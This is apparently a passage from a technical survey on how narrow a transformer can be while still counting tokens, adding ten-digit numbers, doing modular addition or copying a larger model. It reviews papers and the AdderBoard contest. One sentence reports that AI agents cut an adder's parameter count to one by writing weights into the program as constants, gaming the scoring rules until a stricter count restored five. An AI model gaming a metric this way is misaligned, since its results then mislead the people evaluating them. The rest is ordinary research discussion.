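Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer networks to output the count of every token in a sequence of ten, with a vocabulary of 32. They varied the width and the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 128, and trained each combination five times on five million sequences. Several types of network reached almost perfect accuracy at widths below 32. The smallest successful ones used a softmax and were about as wide as the hand-coded binary design. Training never produced the design with a width of 4, perhaps because of the precision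 it needs.

Success in this range depended on the starting weights, and accuracy varied widely between runs for networks with a softmax and a start token. Those networks also did much worse at some sizes when the researchers froze the token embeddings at random values, so training evidently finds directions that suit the task. With sequences of 30 tokens and the same amount of training, every type of network performed far below what the constructions allow. Behrens and colleagues suspect that the larger number of possible inputs makes training harder.

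Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers of width 16, 32 and 64 on longer sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens, with vocabularies from 16 to 512. They divided the average error by the expected count and compared the result with the error from always guessing the average count. With small vocabularies, the networks did much better than guessing, but they gradually got worse as the vocabulary grew, until they were no better than guessing. Wider networks got worse more slowly. At width 64 and length 100, adding layers and heads also delayed the failure.

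The measured curves are gradual, and they shift when the number of layers and heads changes while d and m stay the same. A sharp limit at d = m would produce an abrupt change at the same vocabulary size whatever the depth. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the results as a sharp transition around d = m, and in the abstract of the conference version, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) still report a "sharp theoretical phase transition". The only thing that changes exactly at d = m is whether the tokens can all be perpendicular, which matters for the histogram solution.

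The training data may explain part of the decline. Each network was trained on about 1.5 million sequences regardless of vocabulary size, so each token was the query about 96,000 times with a vocabulary of 16 but only 3,000 times with a vocabulary of 512. Counts also varied less as the vocabulary grew. The researchers drew tokens uniformly and made sure that the query appeared at least once, so in a sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, the right answer is 1 about 82% of the time and high counts are rare. Behrens and colleagues chose their sequences so that high counts were common. Repeating the longer experiments with such sequences, and with the same number of examples per token at every vocabulary size, would show how much of the decline is due to width.

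Networks in the same paper also failed when they were wide enough to hold a full histogram. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with three layers and three heads to find the count of the most frequent token in sequences of 50. With a vocabulary of 16, these networks barely did better than guessing, although all of them had a width of at least 16.

They also tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of up to 30 numbers, asking for an immediate answer. Gemma 2 2B's errors grew quickly as the lists got longer, even though its width is 2,304 and the lists contained at most eight different numbers. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, made much smaller errors on the same lists.

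## Addition: how narrow a network can be

A transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers reads text such as 1234567890+9876543210= and then writes the sum one digit at a time. The two numbers, the two signs and an eleven-digit sum fill 33 positions. A crude count, with one dimension for each of the ten digit symbols and one for each position, gives 43 dimensions. If the network marks only each digit's place (units, tens, hundreds and so on), it needs eleven dimensions for position instead of 33, and the total falls to 21. Yet hand-coded transformers add ten-digit numbers with 2 dimensions, and trained ones with 3.

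The budget includes far more than any single step needs. To write the next digit, the network needs the two digits in that place and any carry from the place before. Their sum is a whole number from 0 to 19, which one activation can hold. Attention can fetch the digits as needed.

### The AdderBoard contest

In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. He then opened the challenge to everyone as AdderBoard, which has separate leaderboards for trained and hand-coded networks.

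An entry has to get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the test adds ten edge cases, such as sums with the longest possible carries. The network must contain self-attention and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it must contain nothing specific to addition. The score is the number of parameters, counting a weight that appears in several places once and excluding any fixed position encoding.

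The 99% rule matters because long carries are rare. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026), Ziming Liu suggests that a network could qualify by combining three neighbouring places, and estimates its accuracy at 99.5%. That estimate is about right for a single digit, but the contest scores whole sums. A mistake occurs whenever two digits add up to at least 10 and the next two places both add up to 9. This can start in eight places, with a probability of 0.45 × 0.01 each, so only about 96% of the sums would be right. Combining four places would raise this to about 99.7%. A network could therefore qualify without handling long carries, although most leaderboard entries score 100%.

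### How the records fell

The leaderboard ranks entries by parameter count, so nobody in the contest was trying to minimise width, but the widths still show what is possible. One version of the leaderboard lists a trained network with 62 parameters and a hand-coded one with 10. Two later results are smaller. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a hand-coded one with 5.

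| Parameters | Width | Weights | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 16 | Trained | Two layers |
| 777 | 7 | Trained | One layer, same table for input and output, easier sums first |
| 456 | 7 | Trained | Matrices built from thinner ones |
| 311 | 4 | Trained | Thinner matrices, long training |
| 122 | 3 | Trained | Position code inside attention |
| 62 | 3 | Trained | Digits on an arc, more shared weights |
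| 57 | 5 | Trained | Digits on an arc, one matrix in three roles |
| 36 | 5 | Hand-coded | Whole sum in one number |
| 10 | 2 | Hand-coded | Position code inside attention, shared weights |
| 5 | Not listed | Hand-coded | Two attention heads, carry read from the last written digit |

Three early thresholds for how small a network could be came from the methods people were using at the time. The entry for the first trained network reports a "phase transition at d=16". Several teams then independently settled on a width of 7, which Papailiopoulos calls the "sweet spot" for early trained models. He also notes that several people saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters. Networks of width 4 and then 3 passed the test soon afterwards, the smallest with less than a tenth as many parameters.

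Most of these entries changed both the architecture and the training, so the table doesn't show which change mattered. *smallest gpt for addition* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because it changed only the training. Its network, with fewer than 300 parameters, first learned to add numbers of varying length, then trained further on the target task and reached 99%.

MicroAdder's training runs suggest that stopping too early can also make a network look too small. For roughly the first 20,000 steps of a typical run, the network gets 50–70% of the digits right but almost no complete sums. Over the next several thousand steps, its accuracy on complete sums jumps to more than 90%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The 57-parameter network made the jump at step 44,000 of 60,000, so someone who stopped at step 30,000 would have concluded that it could not add.

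The choice of training examples also made a large difference. At 75 parameters, only about one in ten of Zarechnev's runs succeeded. He then filled 80% of the early training data with sums that have many carries and phased these out on a fixed schedule. With this change, all three runs at 74 parameters succeeded. If the true success rate were still one in ten, the chance of all three succeeding would be one in a thousand. The report lists only one successful random seed for the 57-parameter network, so its reliability is less clear.

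### Inside a hand-coded adder

An AI agent designed Ganesan's five-parameter network in eight minutes, working from the contest rules and choosing the weights by reasoning. The network got all 10,010 sums right in each of three versions of the test.

The input lists each number with the units first and adds a zero after it, so that it reads a₀ … a₉ 0 b₀ … b₉ 0. The digits of the sum follow in the same order. Matching digits are always 11 positions apart. The fixed position code places the positions around a circle with 11 steps, which gives the same point to the two input digits and the sum digit of each place. One layer then writes the next digit as follows:

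1. One attention head looks one step ahead on the circle. It finds the two input digits of the place that comes next and averages them.
2. A second head looks at the current point on the circle, where it finds the two input digits of the previous place and the digit the network has just written. If s is the sum of those two input digits and o is the written digit, the result is (s − o)/3.
3. A sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, turns this result into a carry of 0 or 1.
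4. The output layer adds the carry to the sum of the two current digits and gives the highest score to the last digit of the total.

The second step works because the written digit already reflects any earlier carry. If the previous place produced a carry, s − o is 10, or 9 if that place also received one. If it produced no carry, the difference is 0 or −1. The sigmoid's threshold corresponds to 4.5, halfway between 0 and 9.

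For 58 + 67, the network first adds 8 and 7 and writes 5. At the next place, s − o = 15 − 5 = 10, so there is a carry, and 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so the network writes 2. At the third place, s − o = 11 − 2 = 9, so there is another carry. The head that looks ahead now finds only zeros, so the network writes the carried 1. The network writes the lowest digit first, so the result is 125.

The zeros after the numbers also handle the two ends of the sum. When the network outputs the units digit, its second head reads only zeros, so the carry is zero. When it outputs the eleventh digit, its first head reads only zeros, so the digit depends only on the carry.

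The network never has to follow a carry through more than one place, because the digits already written record where the carry has reached. A carry across nine places is therefore no harder than a carry across one. An estimate that reserves dimensions for ten separate carries would count information the text already stores.

### Choosing one of ten digits

To choose the digit, Ganesan's network gives digit c the score

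cos(2π(a + b + carry − c)/10).

This is the circle code for ten tokens. Totals of 3 and 13 fall on the same point, so the score identifies the last digit without subtraction. But the network has to compute a cosine at its output, which a standard output layer doesn't do.

Several of the width-2 entries on the leaderboard use a parabola instead. Suppose the last layer holds the list (v, 1), where v is the digit to write. If the output row for digit c is (2c, −c²), its score is

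2vc − c² = v² − (v − c)².

The term v² is the same for every digit, so the digit nearest to v always scores highest. For v = 7, digit 7 scores 98 − 49 = 49, digit 6 scores 84 − 36 = 48 and digit 8 scores 112 − 64 = 48. The right digit still scores highest as long as v is off by less than 1/2. This is the simplest case of the moment-curve solution to document retrieval, where each query has one relevant document.

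A parabola does not wrap around, so the network must first subtract 10 from totals of 10 or more. Two ReLU neurons are enough to do this. For a whole number t,

ReLU(t − 9) − ReLU(t − 10)

is 0 up to 9 and 1 from 10 onwards. Ten times this difference is the amount to subtract. For a total of 15, the neurons output 6 and 5, and the network writes 15 − 10 = 5.

The parabola has a margin of 1 for any vocabulary size, but its scores grow with the square of the token's number. With ten digits, the highest score is 81, which even bfloat16 can represent separately from 80. With more than about 4,000 tokens, the largest squares exceed 16.8 million, above which 32-bit floating point cannot represent every whole number.

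The minimum width is 2 for a standard output layer without per-token constants. With a single activation h, each token's score would be h times a fixed number. The token with the largest number would score highest whenever h is positive, and the token with the smallest would score highest whenever h is negative, so the network could output only two different digits. If the output layer does add constants, they can supply the −c² terms, and the readout needs only the number v.

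### What the parameter counts leave out

These networks rely heavily on fixed position codes. Ganesan's design aligns the digits using only two numbers per position, the sine and cosine of its angle on the circle. Other entries use rotary encoding, which rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. These rotations happen inside the attention layer, so the position takes up no room in the residual stream. This is how a network of width 2 can find the right digits among more than 20 positions.

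Longer numbers need a better position code. Ganesan's design multiplies the match between positions by 60, which gives a neighbouring place less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of the right one. With 1,000-digit numbers on the same kind of circle, the multiplier would have to be almost 500,000. Using more dimensions avoids such extreme values. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a transformer with one layer and two heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with its width. Its position code gives matching digits the same position number, as the 11-step circle does. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with this code on sums of up to 30 digits added 200-digit numbers almost perfectly.

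Numerical precision can also replace width. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes the 36-parameter network, which has a width of 5 and writes the most significant digit first. The network must therefore account for all the carries before it writes anything. One attention head produces the powers of ten, using weights that shrink tenfold with each step of distance. The first MLP multiplies the digits by these powers, and a second layer adds up the products, subtracting those for digits already written. A single activation then holds the part of the sum that remains to be written.

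That activation needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision, more than 32-bit numbers provide, so the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic. If the network wrote the units digit first, it could work with numbers from 0 to 19 instead. So the order of the output digits changes how much a layer has to hold at once, even though the sum contains the same information.

The parameter count depends heavily on the counting rules. The same author counts 95 parameters when including every non-zero weight and 36 when excluding simple copying. More generous rules and small changes to the design would bring the total down to about 12. *TinyAdder*, the code for this network, includes a nine-parameter version, which it describes as pushing the rules. Arch222, in *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder*, counts 22 parameters in a width-3 design, while AdderBoard lists 31 for the entry under that name.

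When Ganesan ran the search again, the agents got the count down to one parameter within minutes by writing four of the weights into the program as constants. A stricter count brought the total back to five. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest that partly closes this loophole by counting frozen parameters and most stored tables. That rule would count MicroAdder's ten frozen position values. None of these changes affects a network's width, so width is a more stable measure than the parameter count.

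### The gap between trained and hand-coded networks

MicroAdder's 57-parameter network uses two of its five dimensions for the digit and three for the position. Its digits lie 7.7 degrees apart on an arc of about 69 degrees, on a circle with a radius of 11. The architecture required a circle, but training determined the arc's length. On such a short arc, one coordinate rises steadily as the digit goes from 0 to 9. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, which describes an earlier version, explains that attention averages the two digits' points on the arc, so this coordinate of the average encodes their sum. The MLP then checks whether the sum is at least 10.

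A short arc is also nearly a parabola. If the last layer produces exactly the point for one digit, that digit scores 11.07² × (1 − cos 7.7°) ≈ 1.1 higher than its neighbours, close to the parabola's margin of 1. Training therefore produced almost the same readout as the hand-written weights, though it could only produce an arc.

Zarechnev compares the sizes of trained and hand-coded networks to measure how many extra parameters are needed when the solution has to be found by training. In March 2026 he put the smallest hand-coded adders at 36 to 40 parameters and his own trained network at 57, which he gave as a ratio of 1.43. The ratio is 5.7 against the 10-parameter design and 11.4 against the 5-parameter design. It rose because people found smaller hand-coded designs while the trained network stayed the same.

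The narrowest trained transformer on the leaderboard has width 3, and the narrowest hand-coded one has width 2. This gap may not reflect a limit of training. Liu trained a network with only two channels and 181 parameters to add ten-digit numbers, replacing attention with short convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions with fixed weights. He suggests that a recurrent network, which processes the digits one at a time, might need just one neuron for the digit and one for the carry.

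"Trained from scratch" also understates how much people contributed. Zarechnev checked each trained network for weights close to zero or to each other, and built those patterns into the next design. This reduced the number of parameters from 242 to 57 in twelve steps. The final network learns its weights from random starting values, but its architecture already contains a good deal of knowledge about the solution.

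Several of the changes failed at first and worked later. In a network of width 6, using one set of normalisation weights throughout limited accuracy to 61.5%, and restricting the attention output to rank one reduced it to 0.08%. Both changes worked at width 5. The two networks also differed in other ways, including the number of heads, so the narrower width may not be why they worked. But failure at one width clearly does not imply failure at every smaller width, so a search for a critical width by repeated halving would rest on a false assumption.

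Trained weights were not a reliable guide to which changes would work, either. Two matrices that MicroAdder now shares were quite different when they were separate parameters, with a cosine similarity of −0.30, but sharing them still worked because training reached another solution. Zarechnev also concludes from a failed run that detecting a carry requires two hidden neurons. That may be true of his design, but Ganesan's needs only one sigmoid.

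Ordinary training probably can't find some hand-coded solutions. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* argues that its own 36-parameter design is one of them, because the design's very large scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Modular addition

The last digit of a sum is the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, also called the sum modulo 10. Researchers often study this operation on its own, with a general modulus p. The network receives numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. A crude dimension count would give each of the p possible numbers its own dimension.

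Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, study networks with a single hidden layer that receive only the number of times each token appears, not the order. They prove that if each hidden neuron applies a sine instead of a ReLU, a width of two (two hidden neurons) is enough for any modulus and any fixed number of addends.

For n addends with sum S, we can construct such a network as follows:

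1. The first neuron gives token j the weight 2πj/p. The weights of the n tokens add up to θ = 2πS/p, and the neuron outputs sin θ.
2. The second neuron gives token j the weight 2πj/p + π/(2n). The extra terms add up to a quarter turn, and the neuron outputs sin(θ + π/2) = cos θ.
3. The output row for answer c is (sin(2πc/p), cos(2πc/p)). The score is then cos(2π(S − c)/p), which is highest when c is the remainder of S.

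The extra term in the second step depends on n, so these weights work for only one number of addends. Adding a constant of π/2 to the second neuron instead makes the network work for any number of addends. The output is again a circle code, so its margin shrinks as the modulus grows.

ReLU networks need more neurons when there are many addends. Huang and Li prove a minimum of (n − p)/(p + 2) neurons for the version without added constants. A short argument shows why the width has to grow. Consider inputs that contain only zeros and ones. As the number of ones rises from 0 to n, the right answer runs through 0, 1, …, p − 1 again and again. Each ReLU neuron can add at most one bend to the scores along the way, so d neurons produce at most d + 1 straight pieces. Within a straight piece, the inputs for which an answer has the highest score form one unbroken stretch, so no answer can win, lose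 and then win again. Each piece therefore covers at most p inputs, and

d ≥ (n + 1)/p − 1.

This bound is slightly stronger than the published one. For 1,000 addends modulo 10, it requires 100 neurons, while Huang and Li's formula requires 83 and a network with sines needs two.

A ReLU network without added constants also can't correctly add both n₁ and n₂ addends unless n₁ and n₂ leave the same remainder modulo p. If every addend is 1, going from n₁ to n₂ addends multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the network gives the same answer both times. In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate on sums much longer than those in training, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance.

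For two addends, neither lower bound requires any neurons, and four ReLU neurons are enough for every modulus. Let t be the sum of the two numbers. The neurons hold t, the constant 1, ReLU(t − p + 1) and ReLU(t − p). As in the ten-digit adder, the difference between the last two is 1 if t is at least p and 0 otherwise. The remainder is therefore

v = t − p(ReLU(t − p + 1) − ReLU(t − p)),

and the parabola score 2vc − c² selects it. All these scores are weighted sums of the four neurons. For p = 97, the margin is 1 and the squares stay below 10,000, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily.

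A small width does not guarantee that a network will learn the right rule from examples. Huang and Li note that a single sine with an adjustable frequency can reproduce any pattern of yes-or-no labels on suitably chosen whole numbers, if those numbers can be arbitrarily large. They therefore limit the size of the inputs and prove that, under this limit, a constant-width network that fits its training data will also do well on new data, given a number of examples roughly proportional to p.

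### Does the embedding have to grow with the modulus?

Acharya and Dhakal (2026) reach a very different conclusion about width in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons to add two numbers modulo p, varying p and the dimension of the learned embeddings. Networks with embeddings narrower than about p dimensions failed to reach 99% accuracy on new sums within a million steps. They conclude that no solution is available unless the embedding has room for p separate waves, one for each frequency.

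The four-neuron construction rules out that explanation. It needs only the value of each number, so a one-dimensional embedding is enough if the layers can add constants, and a two-dimensional one if they can't. Each hidden layer has 128 neurons, which is more than enough for the rest of the construction. Huang and Li's sine network likewise uses a single frequency, and they cite work showing that networks can add using a number of frequencies that grows only logarithmically with p.

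A shortage of dimensions also doesn't explain Acharya and Dhakal's own results well. In the experiments where they varied the modulus and an optimiser setting, networks failed at moduli below 23 but generalised almost at once at moduli of 67 and above. A shortage of dimensions should affect the largest moduli first. The failures at small moduli are more likely due to a lack of examples, since there are only 289 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 17, compared with 9,409 modulo 97. The researchers also found a clear circle when they projected the learned embeddings for p = 97 onto two dimensions.

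The boundary they measured is therefore a limit of their training recipe. Narrow solutions exist, but they have small margins or need large weights, which the recipe's weight decay discourages. Wider embeddings can combine several frequencies and separate the answers more clearly with smaller weights. This could explain why the required dimension grew with the modulus, although Acharya and Dhakal did not test it. Training a narrow network from the hand-coded weights with the same recipe would show whether training merely fails to find that solution or also moves away from it.

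## Predicting the width at which trained networks acquire a task

In the counting and addition experiments, researchers measured a threshold first and then looked for an explanation, and most explanations based on dimensions did not hold up. A harder test of a width budget is to derive the critical width independently, then train networks narrower and wider than that. Even if the predicted and measured widths match, something other than a shortage of dimensions may have produced the threshold.

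### One dimension per task

The clearest success comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks on a mix of common and rare tasks. The simplest version has 32 tasks. Each input x is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and task i is to compute the dot product of x with a fixed direction bᵢ. The 32 directions are perpendicular to each other. The frequency of task i is proportional to 1/i², so the first task makes up 62% of the examples and the last about 0.06%.

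The network is a linear bottleneck. One matrix compresses the input to d numbers, and a second matrix, different for each task, turns these into the answer. Let sᵢ be the squared length of the part of bᵢ that survives the compression. The prediction then takes three steps:

1. The network can compute the surviving part of the dot product but has no information about the rest, so its average squared error on task i is 1 − sᵢ.
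2. Each sᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Because the directions are perpendicular, the sᵢ add up to at most d.
3. If πᵢ is the frequency of task i, the average error over the mix is the sum of πᵢ(1 − sᵢ). It is smallest when the d most frequent tasks each have sᵢ = 1 and the others have 0.

Task i should therefore appear at width i. (The formula printed in the paper counts only the tasks more frequent than task i, which gives i − 1, but the paper's graphs use the right number.)

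This is the one-per-dimension budget, and the setup rules out every way of exceeding it. All the inputs are always non-zero, so the network has no sparsity to exploit, and it has no ReLU to filter out interference. It also has to compress the input the same way for every task, because only the second matrix depends on the task. If the first matrix could too, one dimension would be enough for all 32 tasks, because the network could pass on only the dot product it needs. A transformer receives the task along with the rest of its input, so the exact count does not apply to it.

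Huang and colleagues trained networks at 17 widths from 1 to 64 and counted a task as learned if sᵢ was above 1/2. The results followed the predicted staircase as closely as these widths allow. Between 16 and 32 they tried only every fourth width, so the experiment confirms the later steps to within a few dimensions.

In a fuller version, each task has several directions of decreasing size, and the network should keep those with the largest product of frequency and size. Suppose the frequencies fall as 1/i and the sizes within each task are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The second direction of the most common task then ties with the first direction of the fourth task. The first direction of the 32nd task ranks about 45th, so that task should begin to appear at a width of about 45 instead of 32. The measured losses closely matched this rule's predictions, including when some tasks were more complex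 than others and frequency alone gave the wrong order.

Longer training did not change the result. At six widths, the researchers trained the fuller version for a million steps instead of 100,000, but it still did no better than guessing the average on the tasks that had not fitted.

The critical width for a task in these experiments depends on the whole mix of tasks. A network of width 1 could learn the rarest task perfectly if trained on it alone. It does not learn that task from the mix because using its one dimension for a common task lowers the average error more.

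### Forgetting between examples

The order of the examples can also affect which tasks a network learns. Suppose a network has a bottleneck of width 1 and two perpendicular tasks, one common and one rare, and its single direction starts at a small angle θ from the common task's direction, tilted towards the rare one. Each training step on the common task multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. G such steps multiply θ by about e^(−2ηG), so what the network learned from a rare example fades before the next one arrives.

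To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks improved briefly after each such batch and then lost the gain, while wide ones kept it and improved further. Some networks of intermediate width learned the task only if the gaps were short. The order of the examples does not change the best possible weights, so the width at which training succeeds depends on more than what a network of that width can represent.

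The same pattern appeared in language models, but without a predicted width. Huang and colleagues trained five OLMo models, with widths from 64 to 4,096, on ordinary text that contained a few examples of an invented task. In one such task, 100 random tokens have a hidden order, and the model must predict whether the first of two tokens comes before the second in that order. Larger models learned the task from rarer examples. With one example per batch of about four million tokens, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off early, each at a different value. At ten times that frequency, models of all sizes had about the same task loss when their general language loss was equal.

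The small models probably don't fail at this task for lack of dimensions. Even the narrowest has 64, and in a model that had learned the task, the hidden order occupied a single direction of the residual stream. Changing the activations along that direction changed the answer as expected 96% of the time. Competition between tasks fits the evidence better. In a model of width 192, training on ordinary text often pushed the relevant neurons along the direction that mattered for the task, while in one of width 2,048 the push was almost perpendicular to that direction. But the experiment doesn't isolate width, because the MLP size and the number of heads grew with it, and the smallest model also had half as many layers as the others.

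### Copying a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to copy the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Small students tend to stop improving while their loss is still well above zero. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, attribute this floor to the student's width. If each of the teacher's m features is on with probability p, their minimum-width theorem gives a student of width d room for

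d / (p ln(1/p))

features. The theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important features and that its hidden layer is the main bottleneck. The floor is then the sum, over the features left out, of each one's importance times its average squared value. It should vanish at the critical width

d* = m p ln(1/p).

On average k = mp features are active, so this is k ln(m/k), the formula for sparse recovery with its unknown constant set to one. The formula fails for dense features. When every feature is always on (p = 1), the paper puts the capacity at one feature per dimension, but the formula gives unlimited capacity.

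Sarkar and Deka first tested the theorem on the toy model of superposition, in 48 configurations that combined 10, 20 or 40 features with four levels of sparsity from 80% to 99% and four teacher widths from 3 to 10. They trained students at every width up to the teacher's, with 20 random seeds each. Over 140 data points, the correlation between predicted and measured floors was 0.93, but the mean percentage error was 93.9%. The abstract reports a median accuracy above 93%, which could be consistent with that mean error only if a minority of the predictions were very far off.

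The paper also acknowledges that the formula systematically overestimates the measured loss floors, even though the theorem presents it as a lower bound on the loss. Because students achieve losses below that bound, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be wrong.

The choice of data points probably also makes the formula look more accurate than it is. The 48 configurations contain 312 combinations of setting and student width, and the formula gives a floor above zero for exactly 140 of them. The scores therefore seem to leave out the 172 cases in which it predicts a perfect student. Some of those predictions must be wrong. At 99% sparsity, the formula allows 21 features in one dimension, but the toy model can keep only two apart, by pointing them in opposite directions.

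A version of the formula that leaves out sparsity and allows one feature per dimension had an R² of −0.04, slightly worse than always predicting the average floor. Sparsity clearly matters in the toy model, but comparing a correlation with this R² exaggerates the improvement, because errors of scale lower R² but not a correlation.

For a test on a real language model, Sarkar and Deka used Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. A sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers had 28,665 features in use, with about 218 active at a time, which gives a critical width of 1,065. They then trained five students with the same depth as the teacher:

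| Student width | Predicted floor, relative to width 128 | Measured loss, relative to width 128 | Measured loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 0.503 | 0.764 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 0.140 | 0.555 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 0.020 | 0.494 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.444 | 0.586 |

The predictions put the students in the right order, but almost any theory would predict that narrower students do worse. Multiplying the predictions by a constant does not make them fit (R² = −1.98). Adding a second constant, the same for every width, raises R² to 0.993, but this uses two adjustable numbers to fit five points. A simple power law in the width, with three adjustable numbers and no information about features, reaches 0.998.

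Sarkar and Deka describe the added constant as an architectural baseline and link the last row to the teacher's superposition. But the widest student has the same width and depth as the teacher, so the teacher's weights would give it a loss of zero. Its loss of 0.586 must come from training. Each student was trained on about 490 million tokens, and extending training from 30,000 to 40,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%. The cause is probably too little training, and its effect may differ across widths.

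The experiment also does not test the critical width itself, because the widest student is narrower than 1,065. That number depends on the settings of the sparse autoencoder, which influence how many features are active at once, and the critical width is roughly proportional to that count. For another layer, the paper gives about 7,400 active features in one place and 235 elsewhere. The first figure would put the critical width above 10,000.

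### A match for one loss and a miss for the other

A cleaner prediction concerns language models that write programs. Software can filter such a model's output, for example by removing variable names the program has not defined. *Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026) calculates how much width a model saves if it can rely on the filter. Suppose s names are allowed at any point, and the allowed set varies.

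With the filter, the model only has to get the s allowed probabilities right relative to each other. They add up to one, so they have s − 1 degrees of freedom, and the last layer needs s − 1 dimensions. Without the filter, the model must also bring the probability of every other name close to zero. Any s names must then be able to outrank all the rest, which takes 2s dimensions, as many as the moment-curve solution uses to retrieve s documents.

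Kim tested this on an artificial language with 61 names, of which 12 are allowed at a time. Each statement also contains one of 12 functions, which determines how likely each name is. The predicted widths are 11 with the filter and 24 without it. The network has four layers of width 64, followed by a projection to a narrower final layer. Only the final layer's width varied, so depth and the size of the earlier layers cannot explain the differences.

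With the filter, the excess loss (the loss above the unavoidable minimum) fell from 0.01 at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11 and then stayed about the same. This sharp threshold is exactly where the theorem predicts. However, counting the functions would give nearly the same width, because 12 lists of preferences span at most 12 dimensions. Changing the number of functions while keeping 12 allowed names would show which count determines the threshold.

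Without the filter, the excess loss stayed above 0.8 at widths below 24 and began to drop sharply at width 24. But the network trained at width 24 did not learn a final layer capable of the task, even though one exists. The smallest width at which training found such a layer was 32, where the excess loss was still 0.18, and at width 64 it was still 0.05. Precision may be part of the problem, because the moment-curve solution at width 24 would involve numbers as large as 61²⁴, or about 10⁴³, which is beyond the range of 32-bit floating point unless the network rescales them.

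### Recognising a source of data

In other tasks, width clearly matters but no simple count gives the threshold. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers of width 64 on sequences from a fixed set of random sources. Each source has ten states and a table of the probabilities of moving between them. A network can predict the next state by counting the transitions in the sequence so far, which works for any source, or by recognising the source and recalling its table from the weights. To recognise a source, the trained networks averaged information over the whole sequence into a list of numbers called a task vector, which an MLP turned into predictions.

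Giving each source its own dimension would limit the network to 64 sources. Gibson and colleagues estimate the real limit at about 7,000 by extrapolating how long networks took to start memorising. Extrapolating the share of sources memorised gave about 5,000.

They then built a smaller model in which they could set the dimension of the task vector directly. The number of sources at which memorising stopped being worthwhile grew roughly exponentially with that dimension, as long as the dimension was below 100, the number of entries in a table. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the task vector reduced this number tenfold, so the limit depends on depth as well as width. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space also grows exponentially with its dimension, but the researchers attribute the limit mainly to the difficulty of turning a task vector into the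 right table. They measured the exponential growth in their model but did not derive it.

The same networks had another threshold, at about 94 sources. Below it they went straight to memorising, and above it they learned to count transitions first. The threshold depends on which method the network learns faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting method without changing the network's size, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each source, the threshold rose tenfold. Someone could easily mistake 94 for a dimension count, because each table has 90 free probabilities (nine in each of ten rows).

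Training data can also change how many dimensions a network of fixed width uses. In similar experiments, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) found that networks represent familiar tasks in one subspace and handle unfamiliar ones using a second, nearly perpendicular one. The second subspace appears only if the training data include enough different tasks.

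### Reasoning steps and long inputs

*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests transformers on a shuffled list of links, such as "5 leads to 8" and "8 leads to 3", by asking where a chain arrives after a given number of steps. Its theory concerns depth. Under its rules for how information moves, a network with L attention layers can follow between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps in one pass, depending on the order of the links. For three layers, the limits are three and four steps.

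The theory assumes that the network is wide enough, without giving a number. In training, three-layer networks reached these accuracies on three-step problems:

| Width | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 9.6% | 11.9% | 72.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The problems contain ten links between 11 tokens, so the narrowest network did about as well as guessing among those tokens. Tian and colleagues conclude that a large width is necessary, but the table supports this only for their training recipe. They cite a construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that solves a closely related task with a width that stays constant as the number of steps grows. For three steps, this construction needs only three layers.

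The test also measures generalization, because it uses links of a kind that never occurs in training. A narrow network could therefore hold the information and fit its training data perfectly but still fail. The table gives no training accuracies, and the paper reports no repeated seeds or separate tuning for each width alongside it.

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026) shows that kind of failure in transformers trained to recognise valid arithmetic expressions of up to 12 tokens. Networks of width 8, 16, 32 and 64 all reached 100% accuracy on the training lengths. At 50 tokens, the three narrower networks were close to chance, while the width-64 network stayed at 100% up to 1,000 tokens.

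A network thus needed at most 8 dimensions to fit short expressions, and between 33 and 64 to generalise to long ones with this recipe. The width-8 network had one layer and the others had two, so depth could explain part of its failure to generalise, but not the difference between widths 32 and 64.

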